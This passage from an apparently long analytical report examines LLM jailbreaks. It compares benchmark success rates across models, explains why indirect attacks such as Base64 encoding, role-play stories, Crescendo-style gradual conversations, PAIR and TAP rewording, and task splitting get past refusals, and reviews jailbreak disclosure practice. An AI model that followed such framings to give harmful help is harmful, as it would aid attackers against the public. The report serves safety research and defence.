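The difference matters most when testers compare closed models with open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on December 1, says the company tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is realistic because an attacker can do the same. But the resulting gap reflects both the models' training and the filters, so a company that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters may get better results.

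### Dangerous help without a universal jailbreak

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its testers asked two of them for help with a bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that each platform produced a plan that the GAO judged feasible in under 12 hours. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) reports that all four had first refused.

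These results are compatible with FAR.AI's findings. The GAO tested earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT, before Fable 5 came out, and its testers needed only one plan from each platform, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on three-quarters of a domain's requests. The GAO assigned the two scenarios at random and ran only one test per platform, which is too few to calculate a success rate. Its results label the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which plan.

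### Success rates per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, publishes more recent figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The newest reports, from November 2026, cover three closed models.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
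| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The rate combines single-message attempts with conversations, so it can't show whether a longer conversation helped. Gray Swan also gives no rate for plain requests to compare it with.

Small success rates per attempt can still matter to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would produce at least one chemical success about half the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, success depends heavily on the attacker. In Gray Swan's November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each.

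Scale AI's test covers cyberattacks. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts, each a single message. The prompts used 20 tactics to gain the models' cooperation. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. These rates combine all 20 tactics, so they don't show whether a cover story worked better than an openly hostile request.

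### Why the scores don't form one ranking

The scores measure different things, even when they concern the same model.

| Source | Attacks behind the score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 fixed combinations of techniques | Cost of finding one that works on 75% of a domain's requests |
| Franco | Overt methods, persuasion, PAIR and TAP | Share of attempts that at least four of five AI judges call harmful |
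| Gray Swan | Single messages and conversations about chemical or biological weapons | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| Oathout and colleagues | 1,849 single messages about cyberattacks | Share of prompts that get usable offensive help |
| Artificial Analysis | Four public test sets and one set of common jailbreak techniques | Weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered |

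FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8, while TAP succeeded on 8.5% of Franco's requests. Both results can be true because FAR.AI's method needs one fixed combination to work on most requests, whereas TAP writes new text for each. A model could answer 40% of the requests under every FAR.AI combination and still have no universal jailbreak.

The mix of requests affects the results just as much. With persuasion and TAP combined, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help in 45.6% of Franco's attempts involving psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 did so in 21.9% of those involving developing exploits. Neither Fable model gave harmful help with exploits. A test limited to cyberattacks would therefore make Fable 5.1 look much safer than Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 did worse overall.

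The Artificial Analysis index rewards answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model is harder to jailbreak. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests make up two-thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones make up the rest. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones would score 86. A model that refuses 90% and answers 78% would get the same score, although it lets through ten times as many harmful requests. The index also leaves out manipulation and bias, where the right response is harder to define, so it doesn't cover Fable 5.1's weakest category in Franco's test.

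### Whether the strongest models have improved

Ready-made jailbreaks have become much less effective against the strongest models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of the known jailbreaks tracked by the AI security group 0DIN worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum. Developers can train against jailbreaks they know about, which makes the decline weaker evidence of resistance to new ones. But FAR.AI's combinations were mostly new, and none was universal on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or their predecessors Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

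Progress against indirect jailbreaks is less steady. A single persuasive message almost never worked on Fable 5, so the gap between plain and persuasive requests must have nearly closed on that model. On Fable 5.1, such a message succeeded almost as often as TAP. Kothamasu and colleagues showed that task decomposition still makes a large difference, using agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

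### The spread between developers

Results vary widely between developers in every test. In FAR.AI's results, the cost of a universal jailbreak differs by a factor of more than 200 between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models. In Gray Swan's November contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so public safety may depend more on the weakest capable model than on the average.

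Open-weight models also stay vulnerable for longer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak from social media written for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even if DeepSeek fixes the problem in a later version, it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

A developer's position can change quickly, however. In August, the security company F5's own index had Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (*Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026). In a later F5 table, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High ranks third, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

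## Why indirect requests get past safeguards

Even the best-protected models still comply with some indirect requests, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. At least six explanations are plausible, and several may apply to the same jailbreak. An explanation helps a defender only if it leads to a prediction that could prove wrong, because otherwise it fits every jailbreak equally well.

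### Helpfulness in conflict with safety

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that jailbreaks exploit "competing objectives" in training. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a prompt that the model can't refuse without disobeying an instruction or continuing the text implausibly.

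They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly. One technique made the model open its reply with an agreeable phrase, which made a refusal unlikely to follow. It succeeded on 22% of the requests, but on only 6% when the team replaced the phrase with a greeting. Another technique told the model not to use the usual language of refusal. It succeeded on 25%, and on none when the team reversed the instructions. These controls suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the added text, although the gap between 22% and 6% is only five requests.

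Both techniques are overt. To cover a sad story or a plea for help, the explanation has to assume that the story makes helping count for more. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, express this as a formula. The goal of a request determines the benefits r and penalties b of answering, and its framing determines how much weight w each consideration gets. The model answers if

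w · (r − b) > U,

where U is a threshold learned in training. Suppose that an answer would comfort the user, worth 2, and create a danger, worth −3. If both have a weight of 1 and U is 0, the total is −1 and the model refuses. A sad story that doubles the weight on comfort raises the total to 1, and the model answers. The formula is an assumption borrowed from research on human attitudes, and Farzam and colleagues did not measure the weights in any model.

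If the explanation is right, an appeal that gives the model a reason to help should work better than neutral text of the same length. The evidence for this is weak so far. In tests by Gasmi and colleagues, irrelevant padding worked almost as well as emotional manipulation. Miao and colleagues found that adding statements of distress had little effect on responses to harmful requests, but those statements gave the model little reason to answer, so the prediction still needs a proper test.

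Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would remove the conflict. OpenAI's published method for an earlier model, InstructGPT, penalised the model during safety training for moving too far from its original text predictions. With this method, a model of any size faces a trade-off between learning the safety training and staying close to those predictions.

### Gaps in refusal training

A model learns language and general skills from an enormous range of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It may therefore understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

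Their clearest example is Base64 encoding. It succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, but only 3% to the weaker GPT-3.5, which usually couldn't understand the encoded text. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 without gaining matching safeguards. Ordinary language can expose a similar gap. In *IndicSafeEval*, plain harmful requests without any persuasion succeeded more often in Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi than in English.

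Combining techniques may take a request further from the training examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a combination can succeed even when a model resists each part, and the earlier results for Claude v1.3 support this. Wei and colleagues combined Base64 with the two techniques that exploit competing objectives and succeeded on 21 of the 32 requests. Used separately, the three techniques had 17 successes in total, so between them they succeeded on at most 17 requests.

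Gaps in refusal training are harder to use as an explanation when the request is about a grandmother or a catering budget. Stories and budgets are common in training data, but harmful requests inside them may be rare in the examples used to teach refusal. Without access to those examples, no one can check whether a jailbreak succeeded because training missed it. A fairer test is to train a model against one kind of indirect request and then try others. If the protection carried over to all of them, gaps in training would be a poor explanation for the remaining failures.

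### Social patterns in human writing

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on chat models, but they think the effect most plausibly comes from the human writing that models learn from. In that writing, people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more leniently than strangers, and models may learn which responses usually follow such cues. During later training, people rate the models' replies and tend to reward polite, cooperative ones, which could strengthen the pattern.

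The best evidence comes from pairs of prompts that change a social cue without changing the apparent danger. In the published example for reciprocity, the user gives the model the same notes in both prompts, but describes them as a photograph in the control and mentions copying them by hand in the persuasive version. That effort doesn't affect whether an answer would be harmful, yet the study's reciprocity prompts still raised compliance. The authority example is less clear because it replaces a stranger with a famous scientist, who might also seem more likely to have a legitimate purpose.

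This explanation predicts that models will respond to the cues that influence people, and that removing a cue's social meaning will remove its effect. The Wharton team observed that a survey of people swayed models but a survey of AI systems did not, which fits that prediction. The very large effect of a few polite words on GPT-4o mini fits less well, because people rarely change their answers so completely. Comparing the same model before and after training on human ratings would show whether the pattern comes from the text it was first trained on or from the ratings.

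### Earlier turns as misleading context

In psychology, priming means that something a person has just encountered influences a later judgment. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to chat models. Its software generates a fictional conversation, including the model's replies, that ends with a harmful request. It sends the whole conversation at once, has another model score the answer from 0 to 5, and uses the best conversations to write new ones.

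If scores of 4 and 5 count as successes, the method succeeded on 90% of 50 requests to gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, and on every request to three other open models. The software had many tries and kept the best results, so these rates are a better measure of what a persistent automated attacker can do than of the effect of one misleading conversation.

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, provides a better comparison. It compared a plain request with two longer conversations of similar length. In one, the user kept repeating the refused request with minor changes. In the other, the user began with safe, related subjects and gradually approached the same request.

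| Model | Plain request | Repeated request | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request hardly helped, so the number of messages can't explain the success of the gradual approach. But the repeated requests were at a disadvantage because the earlier refusals stayed in the conversation. Yang and colleagues found that invented refusals made models less compliant, so repeating the request in new conversations might have worked better.

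Li and colleagues also tested different sequences of earlier questions on seven open models. The final request succeeded 89% of the time on average when the questions became steadily more sensitive, 77% when they all stayed mild, and 60% when their sensitivity varied at random. The team concludes that deliberate escalation matters. The effect was clear on Llama 3, where the final request succeeded 82% of the time after escalating questions and 46% after mild ones. But mild questions worked equally well on two models, so a related, harmless-looking opening may sometimes be enough.

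If this explanation is right, a final request should succeed more often with its preparatory conversation than without it. Kumarappan and Mujoo found this for requests about illegal activities on all five OpenAI models, but saw almost no change on Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jordan's harmless opening questions reduced compliance, so the earlier turns probably have to make the request look like a natural next step. The effect may extend beyond harmful requests, since *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which persuasion over several turns changed models' stances in various domains.

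### Safeguards that receive only part of the task

A safeguard can't detect a purpose that doesn't appear in the text it checks. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and distinguished between safeguards that check one message, a whole conversation or several linked conversations. If an attacker splits a harmful task across separate conversations, even a safeguard that checks each one in full may find nothing wrong.

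To address this problem, a safeguard needs to check more of the conversation history. This is nearly the opposite of the remedy for priming. When earlier turns mislead a model, it may help to check the last message alone, as Kumarappan and Mujoo propose.

If this is right, showing the same model the whole task should restore its refusals. The results of Kothamasu and colleagues fit this prediction, since most agents refused nearly all the undivided tasks but few of the divided ones. The divided tasks also used less revealing wording, though, so the missing history may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues did not test attacks split across conversations because they found no suitable software for a controlled experiment. Their case for linking conversations therefore rests on reasoning about how the attacks work.

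### The order in which developers fix problems

Developers start by training models against plain harmful requests and well-known jailbreaks. An indirect jailbreak might then work better only because nobody has trained the model against it yet. In that case, its success would be weak evidence that emotional framing or ordinary-looking work is especially effective.

Wei and colleagues tested a role-play prompt that was popular on a jailbreak-sharing site in April 2023. It worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless question placed inside those prompts. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other techniques worked on Claude. Training against role play had not protected the model from other approaches, which also supports the idea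 that refusal training has gaps.

More recently, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found a similar difference on gpt-oss-120b. Well-known handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 8% of requests and encodings on less than 2.5%, while Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack, succeeded on 56%. Researchers had publicly described Crescendo in 2024, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain its success. Gradual conversations may also be harder to train against, because each one can take a different route.

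If indirect jailbreaks work better mainly because developers fixed direct ones first, that advantage should disappear once developers put as much effort into stopping them. Fable 5 resisted nearly all single persuasive messages, which shows that a developer can close much of the gap. Fable 5.1 did worse, suggesting that the improvement may not last, although Franco tested that model with a stronger attacker.

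### Signals of harm and refusal inside a model

Researchers can examine some of these explanations by looking inside open models. As a model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a pattern associated with harm, researchers average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

harm direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests.

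The closer a new request's activations lie to this direction, the stronger its harm signal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent harm and refusal as different directions in their internal activations. The harm signal is clearest at the end of the user's request, and the refusal signal at the end of the full prompt, just before the model replies. The researchers strengthened each signal in turn while asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal changed the answer from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally left the answer at no, even though it made the model refuse ordinary requests.

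A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In the team's tests, jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal remained strong for some of them. Qwen2, for example, still represented most persuasive jailbreaks as harmful. According to the team's summary of the paper, a detector based on its harm signal recognised 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

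*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful jailbreak on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found a different pattern.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" persona | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Request reworded by PAIR | Weak | Strong | Strong |
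| Request hidden in computer code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The persona jailbreak fits a conflict between objectives, because the model detected the harm but did not refuse. The code jailbreak looks more like a gap in training, because neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal responded strongly. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, made the harm harder to detect before the model began its answer. The harm signal returned once the model started writing, too late to stop the answer.

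The strong refusal signal under PAIR is puzzling, since the model answered anyway. Chua and colleagues' measure evidently misses some of what determines whether the model refuses. They also took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, so the directions may partly reflect differences in style between the collections.

They then trained the models so that harmful requests activated both signals, before and during the reply. The average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak fell almost fivefold on both models, and neither refused harmless requests more often. This supports the idea that a weak connection between recognising harm and refusing leaves models vulnerable. But the training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could explain part of the improvement.

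Farzam and colleagues created 6,269 prompts that combined the same goals with different framings and the same framings with different goals. They then trained a small network to separate goal from framing in a model's activations. The separation was only partial. On Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the part meant to represent framing, and the goal explained 18%. Goal and framing were each most distinct at a different stage of the model's processing, which suggests that a model may handle them somewhat separately.

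A detector that used only the framing part identified jailbreaks with 94% accuracy on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 66% for an earlier method, but the improvement was much smaller on some other models. The result shows that manipulative framing can leave a recognisable trace. It doesn't show that the trace caused the model to comply, and a sincere emotional story might leave a similar one.

### How conversation length changes the signals

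In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft examined five successful Crescendo conversations. They used Llama 3 8B and a version of it with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's processing when its activations resemble those for harmful content.

For each conversation, the team kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how many of the earlier exchanges came before it. A small classifier judged from the model's activations whether each part of the reply was harmful. The classifier tended to mark a smaller share of the same reply as harmful when the model received more of the conversation. The largest drop usually came with the first added exchange. Replacing the conversation with a plain harmful request raised the share again. *GRAF* (2025) also reports that a longer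 history moves harmful requests slightly closer to harmless ones inside a model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues next put the whole conversation into a single user message, so the model's earlier replies appeared as the user's text. The classifier's results were nearly identical and the jailbreak generally still worked, so the context mattered more than the number of turns or their apparent authors. When the team prevented the earlier replies from influencing the final one, the harm signal rose in some conversations but changed much less in others, where the user's messages probably mattered more.

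The same study provides evidence of a gap in training, as protection learned from single exchanges carried over poorly to conversations. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% of the time on the version with circuit breakers. In earlier tests by the defence's developers, circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%.

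The classifier had also learned only from single exchanges. It was over 99% accurate on new single exchanges, but in long conversations it may have reacted to features unrelated to harm. The team studied only five conversations in depth, all of them successful attacks, so the results can't show whether the harm signal stays strong when a gradual attack fails.

### Jailbreaks that need only one message

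Earlier turns and divided tasks can't explain the indirect jailbreaks that work immediately. The grandma prompt put its whole request in one message. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's tests, most requests for offensive content succeeded on OpenAI's models without the earlier conversation. Feng and colleagues rewarded their attacking model for succeeding early.

A single message can contain misleading context, as the pasted Crescendo conversations show. Priming could therefore include any text that changes how a model processes a request, whether in an earlier turn or the same message. But this broader definition makes priming hard to distinguish from the effect of framing in general, and it no longer implies that a preparatory conversation should help.

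For single messages, the remaining explanations are a conflict between objectives, gaps in training, learned social patterns and the order of repairs. Success rates can't separate them, because all four allow a persuasive message to do better than a plain request. The model's internal signals can partly separate them. A strong harm signal with a weak refusal signal points towards a conflict, while a weak harm signal suggests that the model failed to recognise the request as dangerous. The persuasive jailbreaks on Qwen2 mostly fit a conflict, and PAIR's rewordings fit a failure of recognition, so indirect jailbreaks probably don't all work the same way.

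### The two-step effect

Commitment produced by far the largest increase in compliance in the main Wharton study. The user made no emotional appeal and gave no new reason to help, so a conflict between objectives doesn't readily explain why an earlier answer mattered. Learned social patterns could explain it if the model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Misleading context could also explain it if the model treats the earlier answer as an example.

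Bullwinkel and colleagues' results slightly favour the misleading-context explanation. Consistency should matter most when the model gave the earlier answer itself, but presenting the replies as the user's text made almost no difference. However, that experiment used one small model and a different kind of conversation. A more direct test would repeat the Wharton experiment, attributing the first answer to the model in one version and to someone else in another.

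Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues gave the target model invented conversations that labelled earlier replies as its own, although it had never written them. The results show that an attacker doesn't need a real first concession, but they don't show whether the label mattered.

### Differences between developers

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent 40 of the most harmful conversations they had found on gpt-oss-120b to commercial models without changing them.

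| Commercial model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% |

The conversations might work especially well on OpenAI's commercial models because the software developed them on an OpenAI model. But they worked as well on Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, so a shared developer isn't the whole explanation. The commercial services may also have used different filters, and the experiment could not separate the effects of those filters from the effects of the models' own training.

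All these developers train on large amounts of human writing, so learned social patterns may explain why persuasion raised compliance on models from all three companies in the Wharton study. Those patterns don't easily explain why some models resisted much more than others. The differences suggest that safety training and filters cover different techniques, or that developers fixed weaknesses in a different order. To separate the effects of social patterns from those of safeguards, researchers would need to know what each developer had trained against, and then test techniques that were new to all of them.

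### Persuasion when models reason first

Meincke and colleagues argue that because persuasion still works on reasoning models, the susceptibility must come from patterns learned during training rather than from the models' explicit reasoning. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not compare the same models with reasoning on and off. A model might also reason explicitly about a persuasive message and conclude that the request is legitimate.

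In Cisco's comparison, reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. Chua and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible reason. If a model detects harm only after it starts writing, private reasoning could let it do so before the user receives an answer. This remains a conjecture because they measured the signals during the reply itself.

Reasoning would help less if a model already represents a request as harmful but gives more weight to the reason for helping, or if it sees only one step of a divided task and has no evidence of the larger purpose. Measuring a model's harm and refusal signals as it reasons through persuasive prompts and their matched controls could show which of these failures remain.

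## How long a known jailbreak stays usable

Anyone who knows a jailbreak can keep using it until the developer blocks it, which the developer can often do without knowing why it works. The exposure window runs from the jailbreak's first discovery until a fix reaches the product in use, and it includes much more than the time engineers spend on the repair.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can hold it up |
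|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds that the technique works | An attacker who finds it has no reason to tell anyone |
| Report | The finder reaches a team that can fix it | Many developers have no channel for jailbreaks |
| Confirmation | The developer reproduces it and judges its severity | Replies vary between tries, and the two sides may disagree about severity |
| Repair | The developer retrains the model or a classifier | Reworded versions may still work |
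| Testing for false positives | The developer tries the fix on harmless requests | Unusual but honest requests are easy to overlook |
| Release | The developer switches the fix on | A change to the model may have to wait for the next version |
| Arrival | Every product gets the fix | Some deployers use older versions or cloud platforms |

It is usually unclear when a jailbreak was first found, because an attacker may have discovered it before the researcher who reported it. The date it stops working differs between products. A new classifier on the developer's servers can protect every product that sends requests there, but a retrained model protects only the deployers that switch to it.

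A developer can also stop an attack before it has a fix by withdrawing the model, as happened with Fable 5.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a software bug

A programmer can fix an ordinary software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, then repeat the input that caused the failure to check that it now does no harm. A chat model that complies with a request because of a sad story has no such lines to correct, because its reply depends on billions of learned numbers. Users can also express the same idea in countless ways. If the developer blocks a story about a dead grandmother, a user can try a dead uncle, or put the story inside a film script, as one ChatGPT user did in 2023.

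Retraining the model may cover more of these variants, but it is slow because the developer has to collect examples, train the model on them and check that it hasn't become worse at other work. Adding a classifier is faster because the model itself stays the same, but the classifier also interrupts some harmless requests. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, interrupted more routine coding than before.

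Some jailbreaks also depend on an ability that the developer wants to keep. Fable 5, for example, couldn't repair code without finding the flaws in it. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch.

With open-weight models, the window may never close, because the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

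### Measured lifetimes

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online over about a year. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. Months of public circulation therefore didn't guarantee a fix. The 240-day figure isn't quite an exposure window, though, because it doesn't show when OpenAI learned of the prompt or whether the prompt worked throughout.

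Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) reported a similar delay in *Dark LLMs*. They tested a universal jailbreak whose main idea had been online for more than seven months, and many of the models they tried were still vulnerable. Some developers they contacted didn't reply, and others said jailbreaks were outside their bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The delay may be partly because paraphrases are hard to block, since a developer could have stopped the original wording and missed the new version.

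*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a more recent case. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. By August 2026, xAI had sent only an automated reply. It may have fixed the problem without answering, so the lack of a further reply is better evidence of how the company handles reports than of how long the jailbreak worked.

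Jailbreaks can also keep working after a new model is released. By 0DIN's counts, up to 70% of the known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8.

Parts of a jailbreak may remain useful after a developer blocks it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI notes that some of its working jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in about 15 minutes on public forums and in code repositories.

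These examples probably exaggerate the typical delay, because researchers write about old jailbreaks that still work, while a prompt that a developer blocked the next day attracts little attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model, which would help to produce a fair average that includes both.

### Repair from a few examples

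Google has defended having no disclosure programme for jailbreaks by arguing that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Rapid Response*. Their software takes an observed jailbreak and generates many similar ones, a step they call "jailbreak proliferation". The defender then uses the larger collection to adapt the safeguards. The best of five methods retrained a classifier that checks the user's request. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15 on jailbreaks that differed more from the examples.

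Suppose that a jailbreak originally succeeds 48% of the time. A 240-fold reduction leaves 0.2%, and a 15-fold reduction leaves 3.2%. At 3.2% per try, someone who made 20 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.032)^20 ≈ 48%.

With 20 tries, the attacker would be back to the original chance of success, although that many attempts give account monitoring far more to detect. How well a quick fix blocks variants therefore matters as much as how well it blocks the reported prompt.

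The method also works only after someone notices a first example, which is easier when a prompt circulates on a forum than when a small group keeps it private. Task decomposition is even harder to detect and block, because each message looks like ordinary work and a classifier trained on similar messages would tend to block ordinary users.

An outside tester can check whether a fix covers variants of a jailbreak by withholding some of them from the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers representative examples of a flaw but reserves the right to withhold some attack texts for this purpose (*Responsible Disclosure Policy*, August 2026).

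### The cost of a delay

The expected number of successful attacks during an exposure window is

attempts per day × success rate × days.

If people try a hypothetical jailbreak 200 times a day and it works 5% of the time, the expected number of successes is 10 a day, or 180 in total if the fix arrives after 18 days.

| Change | Attempts per day | Success rate | Days | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
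| None | 200 | 5% | 18 | 180 |
| Half the attempts | 100 | 5% | 18 | 90 |
| Half the success rate | 200 | 2.5% | 18 | 90 |
| Half the time | 200 | 5% | 9 | 90 |
| All three | 100 | 2.5% | 9 | 22.5 |

A developer that can't speed up the repair can therefore get the same benefit by closing the accounts behind half of the attempts or by making the technique less reliable. Suppose it takes nine days to confirm the jailbreak and install a rough, temporary classifier that lowers the success rate to 1%. There would be 90 successes in the first nine days and 18 in the other nine, for a total of 108. The classifier would prevent 72 successes, though it might also block many harmless requests.

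The developer may not control the slowest stage. If six of the 18 days pass before the finder reports the jailbreak and the repair takes five, halving the repair time prevents 25 successes, while reporting the jailbreak on the first day instead of the sixth prevents 50.

The formula counts harmful replies but doesn't measure how much harm they cause. One curious user might account for most of the 180, or a single reply might help someone carry out a serious attack. The daily number of attempts also changes, and usually rises once a technique becomes popular.

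### Who accepts jailbreak reports

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of leading models with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Both have an interest in the subject, since Barton-Cooper had tried to report a jailbreak and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. The reporting terms they describe vary even within one company.

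| Developer and subject | Route | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Programme open to anyone | No payment and no confidentiality agreement; researchers coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic and may tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement, which applies even after a fix unless Anthropic consents to disclosure |
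| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty programme for accepted researchers | Confidentiality agreement covering prompts, replies, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method and no guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | Jailbreaks are outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No route for jailbreaks described | Meta's disclosure programme excludes them |

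Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the government intervened over Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit outside pressure for its better terms and would like similar programmes for other dangers. It is reasonable for OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons programmes to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, since publishing it earlier could help someone obtain dangerous instructions. But a permanent ban on discussing the findings outlasts that danger and prevents the public from learning how often the safeguards fail or how quickly the companies repair them.

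Confidentiality agreements can also slow fixes at other companies. A jailbreak found on one company's model may work on a rival's, and the agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to warn the rival. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, described the same problem among researchers in general, many of whom report a flaw to only one developer or to none. They called for legal protection for good-faith research and a coordination centre that would send a standard report to every affected company.

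Legal risk discourages researchers from reporting jailbreaks and developers from answering the reports. A researcher who tests for harmful replies may break the product's terms of use, and a developer's promise not to sue over security research may not cover jailbreaks. The developer may not want a written warning in its files, because a plaintiff could use it to argue negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear explains some unanswered reports, but they give no direct evidence for any company.

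Developers do exchange some of this information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and information about vulnerabilities under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025. It gives no figures for how much they shared or how many fixes followed. The Forum planned to try similar exchanges with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of leading models.

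An independent reporting channel is also beginning to appear. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports of software flaws since 1988 and coordinated fixes with the affected companies. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though its usefulness depends on whether developers respond.

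### Publishing before or after a fix

Early publication can force a slow developer to act. Deployers and users learn of the risk and may switch to a safer product, and other developers learn that they should check their own models. Publication also gives the technique to people who would never have found it.
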